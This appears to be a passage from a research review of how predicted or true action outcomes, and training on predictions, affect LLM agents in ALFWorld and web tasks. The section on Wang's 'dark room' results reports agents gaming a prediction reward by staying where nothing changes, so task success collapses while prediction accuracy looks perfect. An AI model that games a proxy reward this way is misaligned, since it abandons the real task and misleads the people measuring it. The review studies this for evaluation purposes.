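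Research on long prompts only partly supports the restatement account. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that five models did much worse on longer inputs even when they could retrieve all the relevant facts. The paper's proposed remedy is to have the model recite the evidence before solving the problem, which seems similar to what a note does. However, the remedy shortens the problem, whereas Chen and Chen's scorer still reads the history along with the note. In the paper's tests, performance dropped even when the evidence came immediately before the question, with the rest of the long input still present.

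Better evidence comes from ALFWorld itself, where *ReflAct* (Kim, Rhee and colleagues, 2025) had agents write a sentence before each action relating their current state to the goal. Compared with writing nothing before acting, this raised success on 134 games from 76.1% to 93.3% for GPT-4o and from 21.6% to 60.5% for Llama-8B. No world model was involved, so an agent's own text can produce large gains in this game without describing the result of any action. The paper also describes an agent that keeps returning to a cabinet it has already searched, much like the agent with the shelves. However, Llama-8B did worse when it stated only its situation or only its goal than when it wrote an ordinary thought about what to do next, so the text had to connect situation and goal. A note beside a candidate may help for a similar reason, since the scorer has to relate it to the task.

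The contrast between one choice and a whole game could also arise because small effects accumulate. Suppose a note raises the chance of a good choice by 1 percentage point at each step. If the note changes the choice in 5% of decisions, the standard error over 1,590 decisions is about 0.6 points, so the effect could easily go unnoticed. Over 15 steps, however, it would improve at least one choice in about 14% of games, or 19 of 134. The two experiments differ in history length, the source of the candidates and the number of choices, so the contrast cannot show that history length is the cause. Splitting the 1,590 decisions by step number would test the effect of history length more directly.

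The shuffled-note control also doesn't show whether the notes help because they predict an outcome or because they restate the candidate. Shuffled notes lead to 19 fewer solved games than properly matched notes, so not just any text of the right kind will do. But a prediction and a restatement are both about a particular candidate, so shuffling ruins them equally. Shuffled notes are also misleading, and Qwen-27B solves 7 fewer games with them than with no notes. The generic text would have been a more neutral control, but Chen and Chen did not run it over whole games.

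### The part that is prediction

Some of what Chen and Chen call restatement is prediction in the ordinary sense. When Qwen-27B simulates a move to a place it has not visited, the simulation includes the target object 24% of the time. When the agent follows a simulation that includes the target, the object is there in 32% of cases, compared with 16% for first visits without lookahead. With shuffled notes, the rate falls to 17%. Chen and Chen stress that two thirds of the imagined targets are missing, but a forecast that doubles the hit rate contains useful information.

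Even if the agent is only restating its belief that watches tend to be on dressers, that belief is a forecast of what it will see at the dresser, which is what a world model is supposed to provide. The statement of intent, "check the dresser, a likely place for a watch", makes the same forecast. Of these notes, only the recalled observation contains no forecast, and the agent solves 4 fewer games with it than with self-simulation. That difference might be due to prediction or to noise.

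Self-simulation had a small effect on the search as a whole, raising the share of all first visits that revealed the target from 16% to 19%. The share was 18% with recalled observations and 25% with true ones. The agent found objects more often and finished games a step sooner with true observations than with self-simulation, even though it solved about nine games in ten in both conditions. The remaining failures may have causes that no note can fix, such as a good action that never appears among the candidates.

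Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, compared memory with belief more directly. They hand-built a tracker that an ALFWorld agent can query. One version reports only what the agent has already seen, while the full version also lists the places where an unseen object could still be. Memory helped in some settings, and the full version consistently helped more. The list relies on the game's rules about where objects can start, so it gives the agent outside knowledge, which a self-simulation does not. Still, the result shows that information about unseen places helps in this game even when the agent already has a reliable record of what it has seen.

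The strongest evidence against a broad reading of the restatement thesis comes from Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*. They trained a small agent on ALFWorld together with a *critic*, a model that learns to estimate the chance of eventual success from a given state. At each step the agent samples four actions, a world model predicts the result of each, and the critic picks the most promising result. The success rates on 274 games were:

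| How the agent picks among its four actions | Success |
|---|---|
| The most frequent action | 56.9% |
| The critic, with predictions from an untrained world model | 61.7% |
| The critic, with predictions from a trained world model | 66.4% |
| The critic, with true next states | 70.4% |

Gao and colleagues used no recalled or shuffled notes, so restatement and the critic could each account for part of the rise from 56.9% to 61.7%. Restatement is a much less likely explanation for the rise from 61.7% to 66.4%, because training the world model does not change what the agent has seen. Training may have taught the world model a format that suits the critic, but it also improved its guesses about hidden objects. Given one place with the target and one without, the trained world model favoured the correct place 81% of the time, compared with 62% for the untrained model.

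They also removed the newly revealed objects from the true observations, and success fell to 59.1%. The agent did better with an informed guess about a drawer's contents than with an accurate report that omitted them, although the critic may have taken the omission to mean that the drawer was empty. The benefit of predictions persisted with stronger agents. Across nine trained policies, choosing by the trained world model's predictions added 2.3 to 12.1 points.

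Chen and Chen say that learned world models may behave differently. Their result is about a model without special training that reads its own predictions. It does not show that lookahead in general works by restatement.

### How far the result extends

The Gemma-31B results support the thesis much less than the Qwen-27B results do. Self-simulation solves 8 more games than reranking, with an interval from about 1 to 15, but the recalled observation adds only 2 games and the statement of intent 4, and neither gain is statistically significant. The share of return visits barely changes, from 40% to 39%, so the mechanism that seems to explain Qwen-27B's gain is missing. The reactive agent, which simply takes Gemma-31B's most likely action, solves 104 games. Reranking solves 95 and self-simulation 103, so a developer would do better to remove the planner.

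Each condition ran with a single random seed. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that when six agent setups were each run ten times on a set of software tasks, the score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. On 134 games, that would be 3 to 8 games. The 12-game gain from self-simulation is larger than this, and its interval reflects much of the same randomness. Self-simulation differs from true observations by 2 games and from recall by 4, and both differences are well within this variation. If we treat the runs as independent, the standard error of the 4-game difference is about 5 games. "Two thirds of the gain" therefore roughly describes one run and does not estimate how much restatement contributes in general.

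Self-simulation does not always help in ALFWorld, either. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also used one model as both agent and world model, on 134 ALFWorld tasks with up to five attempts at each. The agent drafts an action, reads a prediction of its result and then decides again, without comparing several candidates. With GPT-5.4-mini and a standard prompting method, it solved 66 tasks without predictions and between 52 and 58 with each of three kinds of prediction. It reached 68 only when a filter hid the predictions in which the model had little confidence.

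One of Zhang and colleagues' controls does fit the restatement account. They had improved the world model by letting it store the real results of earlier actions, and in this control they erased that memory before each new task. Task success fell by less than 1 point, even though a similar reset in a separate prediction test lowered the share of exactly correct ALFWorld predictions from 52.9% to 43.9%. The agent could still learn from its earlier attempts at the same task, which may have hidden some of the harm.

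The models in these experiments are far smaller than today's best, and ALFWorld may be too easy to show what a stronger model gains from lookahead. Kumar and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solves most ALFWorld tasks without help and rarely attempts an action that fails, so warnings that an action can't be executed would prevent few failures. On a harder game with a restricted field of view, the same model improved substantially when it could ask where unseen objects might be.

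A larger model may also use a prediction differently. In Chen and Chen's planner, the scorer always sees each candidate's note. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, gave agents an exact copy of the environment and let them choose whether to try an action there first. Most models, with the exception of the GPT-5 family, did slightly worse on average with this option than without it, even though the copy always gave correct results.

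## Supplying predictions from another source

Control texts change the model's notes but leave it in both roles. Testers can also keep the *chooser*, the part of the agent that decides between actions, and take the predictions from another source. If the shop's agent wrongly predicts that customers can cancel a parcel in transit, a different model or the shop's own software might supply the correct prediction. If the agent then chooses better, it could use a good prediction that it had failed to write itself.

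### Predictions from another model

Chen and Chen ran this test on the same 1,590 ALFWorld decisions, with the same candidates and scorers. Llama-8B's own simulations had not helped it, but when it used Qwen-27B's simulations, its accuracy was 5.0 points higher than without notes, and the share of decisions in which it picked a failing action fell from 20.7% to 12.5%. Gemma-31B's accuracy was 1.0 point lower with Qwen-27B's simulations. Llama-8B's simulations, which describe most failing actions as working, lowered Qwen-27B's accuracy by 3.3 points and Gemma-31B's by 2.5.

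Chen and Chen infer that a prediction helps when it contains information the chooser lacks. Qwen-27B is far better than Llama-8B at predicting which actions the game will execute, but no better than Gemma-31B. The losses show that a wrong prediction can also override correct information the chooser already had.

The results give little support for the alternative explanation that a model does best with its own notes because it is used to their wording. All three choosers did better with Qwen-27B's notes than with Llama-8B's, by about 6 points for Llama-8B itself, 3 for Qwen-27B and 1.5 for Gemma-31B. Gemma-31B did about 1 point better with its own notes than with Qwen-27B's, which could be due to familiarity, slightly better predictions or noise. Giving Gemma-31B's notes to the other two models would help distinguish these causes, but Chen and Chen report no such run.

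Swapping the predictor changes more than the knowledge in the notes, since Qwen-27B may also write more clearly or make better guesses about hidden objects. Chen and Chen therefore ran an *oracle repair*, which keeps each model's own simulations and uses the game to correct only the predictions of whether an action can be executed. If the action fails, the note becomes "Nothing happens." If the model wrongly predicted a failure, the game's real reply, without its list of objects, replaces the prediction. Compared with no notes, this raised accuracy by 5.2 points for Llama-8B, 2.1 for Qwen-27B and 2.3 for Gemma-31B. Llama-8B gained almost exactly as much from the repair as from Qwen-27B's notes, so knowing which actions can be executed could account for nearly all the benefit of the swap.

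The larger models gained less because they rarely picked failing actions to begin with. Llama-8B had more to gain but didn't make full use of the corrections. Its share of failing choices fell by about 11 points, from 20.8% with its own simulations to 10.1%, but its accuracy rose by only about 6 points, so it sometimes replaced a failing action with another wrong one. It still picked an action whose note read "Nothing happens." in one decision in ten. A model can therefore gain little from perfect information because it chooses poorly, even if the information is useful.

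The size of these gains also depends on how Chen and Chen built the test. One of the four candidates always fails, so a correct warning always eliminates a wrong answer.

### Predictions taken from the real environment

Testers can also show the chooser what each action really leads to, as the true-next-state notes did in ALFWorld.

Chae and colleagues did the same on websites, where seeing the resulting pages raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53% to 73%. The 73% is not comparable to their 49%, which is the average for four models that saw only the current page.

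As in ALFWorld, part of this gain may come from information that no world model could predict, such as the results of a search. The web experiment has no control like the true-dynamics note, so the 20-point gain is an upper limit on what a forecast could add, and the actual contribution is probably smaller.

Over whole tasks, true outcomes seem to have a much smaller advantage over predicted ones. Chae and colleagues compare their agent with the tree-search agent of Koh and colleagues, which visits the real pages before choosing. Visiting pages raised that agent's success from 15.0% to 19.2%, while predictions from a trained world model raised their own agent's success from 12.8% to 16.6%. The gains of 4.2 and 3.8 points are close, but they do not show that the predictions were nearly as good as true outcomes, because the chooser was not fixed and the agents also differed in how they searched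 and what they saw of a page. Developers want predictions because they save time. The agent using them took 140 seconds per task, while the tree-search agent took 748.

Zhang and colleagues kept the model that chooses actions fixed and varied the predictions it received. Their agent, built on Google's Gemma-4-26B, received no prediction, a noisy one or a perfect one, and they measured how often its next action exactly matched a teacher's. Compared with no prediction, noisy predictions lowered this match rate and perfect ones raised it. The agent's choices therefore depend on whether it receives predictions and how accurate they are.

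How much more this result shows depends on which action the perfect prediction describes. If the agent drafts an action and then reads what that action would do, the prediction is a real forecast. But if the agent reads what happened after the teacher's action, it can infer the answer. For example, "You pick up the soapbar 1 from the toilet 1" reveals that the teacher took the soap. A test that counts exact matches with the teacher's action would reward the agent for copying it and penalize an equally good alternative.

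Zhang and colleagues found that a large improvement in prediction had a small effect on success in whole tasks. They compared two world models built on the agent's own language model. One predicts up to five steps ahead from what the model already knows. The other also retrieves records of what earlier actions did and rules drawn from its past mistakes, so outside knowledge need not come from a second model. The table gives the share of one-step predictions that exactly matched the real observation and the number of tasks the agent solved in at least one of five attempts. ScienceWorld is a text game about school science experiments.

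| World model | ALFWorld, exact predictions | ALFWorld, tasks solved (of 134) | ScienceWorld, exact predictions | ScienceWorld, tasks solved (of 90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 32 | – | 40 |
| Imagination | 1.5% | 34 | 0.4% | 31 |
| Records and rules | 52.9% | 33 | 51.6% | 42 |

On ALFWorld, the far more accurate world model made no difference. On ScienceWorld, it avoided the harm that imagination caused, but the agent solved only two more tasks with it than alone. One reason is that predictions seldom changed the agent's actions. In a version that showed only confident predictions, the agent revised its drafted action in 9% of the steps where it saw a prediction on ALFWorld and 17% on ScienceWorld.

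### An exact simulator that the agent may consult

In the experiments so far, the tester decides when the chooser sees a prediction. Qian and colleagues left that decision to the agent, which could first try an action in an exact copy of the environment. They tested nine models that read images as well as text, on four tasks: crossing a frozen lake, moving through a home, handling objects with a robot arm, and pushing boxes in the puzzle game Sokoban. They ran the agents in three modes:

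- In the *invisible* mode, the agent doesn't know about the simulator and carries out every action for real.
- In the *normal* mode, the agent knows about the simulator and decides at each turn whether to simulate an action or carry it out.
- In the *forced* mode, its instructions require it to simulate actions before carrying them out.

Average success was 4 to 8 points lower in the normal mode than in the invisible mode for six models and unchanged for one. It was 2 points higher for GPT-5-mini and 1 point higher for GPT-5. The forced mode lowered the average for all nine models, for example from 47% to 38% for GPT-5 and from 27% to 4% for GPT-4o-mini.

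Qian and colleagues also report that five of the nine models called the simulator for fewer than 1% of questions in a separate set about images, where the simulator was a video generator and not an exact copy. With the exact copy, the share of episodes with at least one call ranged from 7% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to almost 100% for Llama-4-Maverick, which also had the largest loss in the normal mode.

It would be a mistake to conclude that exact predictions are worthless to these models. The comparison between the invisible and normal modes measures the effect of offering a tool:

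effect of access = share of episodes with a call × average effect of the calls in those episodes + effect of everything else that changed

Suppose an agent calls the simulator in 20% of episodes and gains 10 points in those episodes. This raises its overall score by only 2 points. If the longer instructions lower its score by an average of 3 points across all episodes, its overall score falls by 1 point, even though the predictions helped whenever it used them.

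The last term can be large. In the normal mode, Qwen2.5-VL-72B called the simulator in only 1 of 300 navigation episodes, but 93 episodes ended differently than in the invisible mode, 46 of them better and 47 worse. A simulation could have caused at most one of these changes. The rest must come from the changed instructions or ordinary variation between runs. Qian and colleagues label such episodes as ones where the world model helped or hurt, so their counts include many changes that no prediction caused.

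Simulating also leaves fewer turns for acting. An episode has at most 15 turns, and in the procedure Qian and colleagues describe, a simulated action uses up a turn just as a real one does. In the forced mode, GPT-4o-mini averaged 12.3 simulations in episodes of 14.4 steps, which leaves about two real actions, compared with 9.3 in the invisible mode. With so few real actions, we would expect its collapse to 4% however good its foresight was. Qian and colleagues don't think step counts explain the main differences, but a fairer test would allow the same number of *real* actions in every mode.

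Their own explanation is that the agents manage foresight badly. They repeat themselves, plan too much, misread simulated results, and often simulate a single guess to confirm it instead of comparing alternatives. This is plausible, and a result from Chae and colleagues fits it. Their agent solved 11.6% of map tasks without predictions. It solved 13.4% when it used a trained world model only to reconsider one proposed action, and 22.3% when it sampled several actions and a scorer compared their predicted outcomes. The last two setups used the same world model, although the extra candidates and the scorer may account for some of the difference.

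To measure how much exact predictions help the agent, a tester would have to show one beside every candidate, as Chen and Chen do, and not count reading it as a turn.

### When the predictor gives away the answer

A stronger model's notes may help a weaker chooser by judging the candidate actions as well as predicting their results. For example, a strong model might write this note for the shop's agent: "Order 1042 is cancelled, which is exactly what the customer wanted." The first half predicts the result, and the second half judges it. A scorer that understands nothing about the shop could give this candidate the top rating by following that judgment. The strong model would then be choosing the action, but the test would count the benefit as evidence of its skill as a world model.

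In some agents, the world model gives advice by design. In *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the world model predicts the outcomes of actions and also recommends a next step when the agent seems to need help. WebDreamer solved 18 of 56 tasks on its own, 19 with a loop that revises rejected actions, and 20 with both the loop and the recommendations. The one-task gain from the recommendations is too small to interpret, and even a ten-task gain would not show that the agent benefits from predictions.

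A prediction is most likely to include advice when the predictor knows the goal. The world models of Chen and Chen, Chae and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues all receive the task along with the action. This helps because a web page contains far more than a short prediction can cover, and the task indicates which parts matter. But the model may also use the task to recommend an action. Chen and Chen limit this by asking for the game's exact reply in one or two sentences, which leaves little room for judging the action. Their oracle repair, which contains no advice from a stronger model, helps Llama-8B about as much as Qwen-27B's notes do. This suggests that the notes' benefit doesn't depend on such advice.

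Testers can check whether the notes leak the answer by showing them to the chooser without the task or the history. In the ALFWorld test, a random pick is right about 26% of the time, and a chooser that only avoids the failing action would be right about 35%. A much higher score would suggest a leak. Some actions look useful whatever the task is, so the chooser's score with the true-dynamics notes, under the same conditions, is a better baseline than chance.

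### Reading a grid of choosers and predictors

Running each chooser with each predictor separates the two roles, whereas replacing one shared model with another changes both at once. Shen and colleagues ran WebDreamer on the same 56 tasks with two different models, each filling all the roles. Compared with a reactive agent, lookahead solved 1 more task with Qwen3-VL-Plus and 7 more with GLM-4.5v. GLM-4.5v may be the better predictor or the better scorer, or it may have had more room to improve, since its reactive agent solved 12 tasks and Qwen3-VL-Plus's solved 17.

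The results of Chen and Chen fill a small grid. The entries are the percentage of correct choices.

| Chooser | No predictions | Llama-8B's predictions | Qwen-27B's predictions | True dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 67.7 | 66.5 | 72.6 | 74.8 |
| Qwen-27B | 85.3 | 82.1 | 85.2 | 88.0 |

Each row shows how much the source of the predictions affects one chooser's results. Qwen-27B's predictions give Llama-8B about 70% of the gain it gets from the true dynamics. The differences between choosers, shown in each column, are larger. Even with Qwen-27B's predictions, Llama-8B scores almost 13 points below Qwen-27B without any predictions, so a developer who can run the larger model should use it as the chooser. The grid can't isolate the effect of training an agent to predict, because that training changes the chooser as well as the predictor.

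Other evaluations may produce different patterns:

| Pattern | Likely explanation | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| The weaker chooser gains from the stronger predictor, and the stronger chooser gains from neither | The weaker chooser lacked knowledge that the predictions supplied | Correct one kind of error in the weaker model's own predictions |
| Each chooser does best with its own predictions | The models share wording or assumptions with themselves | Rewrite all predictions in one style |
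| True outcomes help, but no model's predictions do | The predictions are too inaccurate, or the true outcomes contain facts that nobody could predict | Hide the unpredictable facts |
| Even true outcomes don't help | The chooser ignores them or already knows enough, or the right action is not among the candidates | Supply wrong outcomes, and inspect the candidates |
| Access to an exact simulator doesn't help | The agent rarely calls it, uses it badly or runs out of turns | Put the true outcome beside every candidate at no cost in turns |
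| A stronger model's predictions help more than true outcomes do | The notes contain more than a forecast, such as a recommendation or a reminder | Hide the goal from the predictor, and test the notes without the task |

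## Testing whether training an agent to predict improves its actions

In the tests described so far, the agent received predictions as text. Developers can also train a model to predict what actions do, then use that same model as the agent. They hope that learning how a shop's software reacts will help it choose better actions, even without being shown a prediction. Testing this requires different controls, because the training changes the agent as well as the predictor.

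### Rewarding accurate predictions

Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small Alibaba model, on ALFWorld. The model first plays the training games, and each step becomes an example with a history, an action and the observation that followed. During training, the model reads the history and the action, reasons in writing and predicts the observation. An *embedding model*, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that similar meanings get similar lists, compares the prediction $\hat{o}$ with the real observation $o$:

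$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \cos(E(\hat{o}), E(o)) > 0.8 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $E$ is the embedding model, and the cosine is 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction.

The training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), has the model make several predictions for the same example. It then compares each reward with the others in the group:

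$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If two of eight predictions earn a reward, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so $A_i$ is +1.73 for those two and −0.58 for the other six. The algorithm makes text with a positive $A_i$ more likely and text with a negative one less likely. If all eight predictions get the same reward, every $A_i$ is zero and the rewards have no effect.

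The model's success on ALFWorld household tasks rose from 13.0% to 32.6%, although it never received a reward for finishing one. The share of its predictions that earned a reward rose from 16.8% to 76.2%. Human annotators, who applied a stricter standard, found a rise from 11% to 67%.

### What a before-and-after comparison mixes together

The agent both predicts and acts better after the same training, so better prediction may not be why it acts better. The model writes thousands of passages of reasoning about ALFWorld during that training, and it may pick up other habits that help it act, such as paying attention to objects it has already seen.

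Yu and colleagues tried to rule this out by training on the same data with a reward for well-formed output only. Success reached just 15.1%, and they concluded that the gains come from learning to predict. This control is probably weaker than it looks, because GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of outputs. If a model nearly always writes well-formed output, the rewards in a group are usually identical, so training would have changed the model little even though it saw the same data.

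### Mismatched targets and coin flips

Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, used controls that keep the training going. They started from the same Qwen2.5-7B model and trained it on 20,000 ALFWorld steps in three ways:

- With *true targets*, the reward depends on similarity to the observation that really followed.
- With *mismatched targets*, it depends on similarity to a real observation from a different example. In the shop, this would be like grading a prediction about cancelling the lamp against the reply to a look-up of the kettle.
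- With *coin-flip rewards*, each prediction earns 1 or 0 with equal probability, whatever it contains.

Another language model judged the accuracy of predictions for 1,200 steps that were not in the training data. It ignored details that nobody could know in advance, such as the contents of a closed drawer.

Each agent then made 64 attempts at every game. *Pass@1* is the average share of attempts that succeed, and *pass@64* is the share of games that the agent solves at least once in 64 attempts. In general, if $c$ of $n$ attempts at a game succeed, the estimated chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

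$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

Pass@1 and pass@64 can differ widely. An agent that always solves 3 games out of 10 and never solves the others scores 30% on both. An agent that solves each of 9 games in a third of its attempts and never solves the tenth also has a pass@1 of 30%, but its pass@64 is 90%.

Che and colleagues tested the agents with and without a list of the currently possible actions in the prompt. All figures are percentages.

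| Training | Prediction accuracy | Pass@1, with list | Pass@64, with list | Pass@1, no list | Pass@64, no list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.75 | 11.48 | 56.20 | 0.02 | 1.09 |
| True targets | 57.00 | 37.30 | 83.94 | 8.95 | 52.92 |
| Mismatched targets | 27.25 | 34.55 | 83.21 | 14.52 | 70.80 |
| Coin-flip rewards | 52.75 | 30.41 | 87.23 | 14.34 | 74.09 |

With the list, training on true targets raises pass@1 by 25.8 points. Training on mismatched targets raises it by 23.1 points, even though it makes the model's predictions much worse than they were before training. Correct content therefore accounts for about 2.8 points, or 11% of the gain. Training on coin flips alone raises pass@1 by 18.9 points.

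Correct targets still help on a single attempt when the list is available. Their advantage over mismatched targets disappears when the agent gets eight attempts, which suggests that correct targets make the agent succeed more often on games it could already solve.

Without the list, training on true targets works worst of the three kinds of training. The untrained agent almost never succeeds here, because 98% of its steps produce no valid action. Much of the improvement from training must therefore come from learning to write commands that the game accepts, which evidently doesn't require correct observations.

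### How firm is the figure of 2.8 points?

The estimate depends on the control. True targets add 6.9 points compared with coin flips. Che and colleagues also scored predictions against the true targets and then shuffled the scores within each group, so a prediction could receive another prediction's score. This lowered pass@1 by 8.9 points, while the same shuffling with mismatched targets lowered it by only 2.8. Mismatched targets are the closest control because they change only the target, but anyone who quotes the 2.8 points should also give the larger figures.

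Mismatched targets are still real observations, so the model can learn from them what ALFWorld observations look like and which objects tend to appear. The 2.8 points measure the value of matching each outcome to its action, so they could understate the value of learning about the environment. They could also overstate it, because mismatched targets teach the model false outcomes, which may do some harm.

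Another problem is that true targets did not improve the predictions much. Accuracy rose by 11 points, but coin flips produced 7 of those points without any targets. The experiment therefore shows that the agent can improve without better predictions, but not what a large improvement in prediction would have done.

Prediction accuracy improved more on ScienceWorld, where training on true targets raised it from 37% to 72% and training on mismatched targets lowered it to 10%. Pass@1 was 0.7% without training, 1.7% with true targets, 1.1% with mismatched targets and 1.3% with coin flips. True targets gave the highest pass@1, but an agent that fails 98% of the time may lack too many other skills for good predictions to help.

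The result does not seem specific to GRPO. Che and colleagues also tried *self-distillation*, in which a fixed copy of the model reads the next observation in advance and the trained model learns to match that copy's word probabilities. On ALFWorld with the list, pass@1 was 29.3% when the copy read the true observation and 26.7% when it read a mismatched one. Reading the correct observation therefore accounted for 2.6 of the 17.8 points gained.

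### What the training changed instead

All three trained agents waste fewer steps. With the list, the share of steps that produce no valid action fell from 63% to 14–20%, and the share spent repeating a cycle of observations and actions fell from 25% to 2–3%. The agents also compare alternative actions more often in their reasoning, though in only 10–13% of steps.

In one game, an agent trained on mismatched targets has to heat an apple it is holding. It reasons that the microwave won't work and considers the stove, then tries the microwave anyway, which works. The agent solved the problem because it was willing to try an action that it had wrongly predicted would fail.

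It is less clear why random rewards should teach such habits, since a coin flip favours no answer on average. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, reports the same effect in mathematics, where random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a set of problems by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, while Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. The review lists three competing explanations: the algorithm may amplify habits the model already has, the model may have seen the test problems before, or stronger models may benefit more. The effect depends partly on the model being trained, since in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) two versions of one model ended up with different results after training on identical responses with identical random rewards.

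That matters here because Che and colleagues used only Qwen models. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), Qwen3-8B also improved after training that rewarded incorrect answers, while Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B did not. With a Llama agent, coin flips might help very little, and correct content could account for much more of any remaining gain.

### When the agent can make its own predictions easy

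Yu and colleagues train the model to predict recorded steps. A developer might prefer to reward the agent's predictions during play, since success is rare and a reward at every step gives the agent more to learn from. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, found that this can ruin the agent's performance.

Wang's agents, built on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, earn 10 points for completing an ALFWorld task. At each step they also predict a few features of the next observation, such as the agent's location, and receive an additional reward of $\lambda(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1})$, where $\Phi_t$ is the accuracy of the prediction at step $t$, between 0 and 1, and $\lambda = 0.1$. Over a whole game the intermediate terms cancel, so these rewards add up to $\lambda(\Phi_T - \Phi_0)$. This total can't exceed 0.1, which looks negligible beside the 10 points for success.

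But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group. When every attempt in a group fails, the task reward is the same for all of them, and the differences come mainly from the prediction rewards. If $s_i$ is the prediction score before multiplying by $\lambda$, then

$$A_i \approx \frac{\lambda(s_i - \bar{s})}{\lambda\,\sigma_s} = \frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{\sigma_s}$$

and $\lambda$ drops out. For example, rewards of 0, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06 give the best attempt a value of 1.34, and so do rewards a tenth as large. Small penalties for invalid actions complicate the picture, but Wang's measurements agree with the formula. The largest values were 7.2, 9.1 and 7.3 for $\lambda$ of 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01, and the agent collapsed each time.

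The easiest way to predict the next observation is to stay where nothing changes. The 4-billion-parameter agent's success rate reached 34% early in training, then fell to zero, while its prediction accuracy rose to 100%. A collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter agent visited 1.25 locations per game, compared with 4.6 for a healthy one, and 93% of its actions repeated the previous action. The collapsed agent made far fewer invalid moves than the healthy one. Wang compares this to the *dark room problem*, the old puzzle of why animals don't just stay in a dark room if, as some theories hold, they minimise surprise.

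Removing the division by the standard deviation prevented the collapse. The agent then solved 52.9% of 140 games, but an agent trained with the same change and no prediction reward solved 57.9%. Making the change after a collapse did not reverse it.

A tester who looked only at prediction accuracy would have called the collapsed agent a perfect world model. Testers need to measure accuracy on a fixed set of steps, as in the audit by Che and colleagues, rather than on situations the agent chooses.

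### Placebo targets

Wang also tried a gentler method, which leaves the task reward alone and adds a separate exercise in which the model learns to reproduce a given target text. The targets were either the true features of the next observation or one of several placebos. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter model on 140 games, with one run per row and the same random seed:

| Additional training | Games solved |
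|---|---|
| None | 42.9% |
| No target text, but twice as many training passes | 48.6% |
| Random words without the usual format | 67.9% |
| True features | 68.6% |
| True features from other steps | 81.4% |
| Random words in the usual format | 87.1% |

The placebos do as well as training on correct content, or better, so the 26-point gain between the first and fourth rows doesn't show that learning to predict helps. We shouldn't read much into how the conditions rank, because healthy runs that differ only in their random seed vary by up to 17 points, and true features averaged 59.5% over three seeds against 44.1% for no additional training. But no comparison shows a measurable benefit from correct content. Wang thinks the exercise acts as a *regularizer*, which steadies training whatever text the model has to reproduce.

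The exercise does not reliably help, though. In WebShop, a simulated online store, two runs with true features solved 63% and 46% of tasks, compared with 60% without the exercise. With the 8-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, one run with true features reached 85%, while two others collapsed to zero. The single run with features from other steps reached 79%. Wang suspects that correct targets are riskier at this size, but that single run could easily have avoided collapse by luck, even if its risk was also two in three.

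### Why content matters in a note but hardly in training

This experiment tests something different from the one that used control texts at the moment of choice, although their results seem to contradict each other. With control texts, wrong notes made the agent choose worse and true ones made it choose better. Chen and Chen call their finding the opposite pattern. But a note is in the scorer's prompt when it rates an action, whereas a training target changes the weights, and the agent may never use what it has learned when it acts.

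Che and colleagues provide some evidence that learning to predict outcomes can have little effect on a model's actions. They trained one model on true next observations and another on mismatched ones, then compared the two at 710 fixed points in ALFWorld games. The odds of the true observation over a mismatched one were typically about 10,000 times higher under the first model than under the second. Yet the two models chose similar actions after reasoning in writing.

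One possible reason, according to *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), is that the environment determines what an observation contains, and much of it may be irrelevant to the decision. The paper proposes training on the information the agent needs for its next choice instead. Another remedy would be to have the trained model write its predictions beside the candidate actions, as in lookahead. Gao and colleagues did this with a separately trained world model, and its predictions improved the agent's choices. Nobody has yet tested models trained on true and mismatched targets with the same planner. Doing so would show whether the knowledge gained in training becomes useful once the agent has to read the predictions.

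### Limits of the training results

The evidence comes from Qwen models with at most 8 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading agents. It covers two main ways of training on predictions, by reward and by imitating a target. All the comparisons between correct and incorrect content use text environments. On VisualWebArena, where the agent sees screenshots, Che and colleagues tested only coin flips as prediction targets. Training on them raised pass@64 from 34.8% to 39.8% and pass@1 from 11.5% to 12.7%. Without a run on true targets, we can't tell what correct content would have added.

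The audit also compares only one training run per condition. Wang's three baseline runs, identical except for the random seed, ranged from 40.7% to 48.6%, so a difference of 2.8 points on ALFWorld could be noise. The 18.9-point gap between coin flips and no training is much less likely to be noise.

Finally, developers often use prediction training as preparation for training on task success, which neither set of controls covers. Yu and colleagues report 87.9% on ALFWorld with this preparation and 81.0% without it. *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), from an overlapping group, reports a similar advantage over three runs and finds that the prepared agent explores a wider range of states and actions. Coin flips might also produce this wider exploration. But Gupta and colleagues (2025), cited by Che and colleagues, found that models with a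 more accurate internal picture of a Rubik's cube gained more from later training. Repeating the two-stage training with mismatched targets in the first stage would show whether correct predictions matter in that stage.

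## Testing whether a model gains from running its own test environment

Most of the experiments so far used a real game or website to determine whether the agent had succeeded. In Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's February 2026 benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 simulates an iPhone for 16 agents, including itself.

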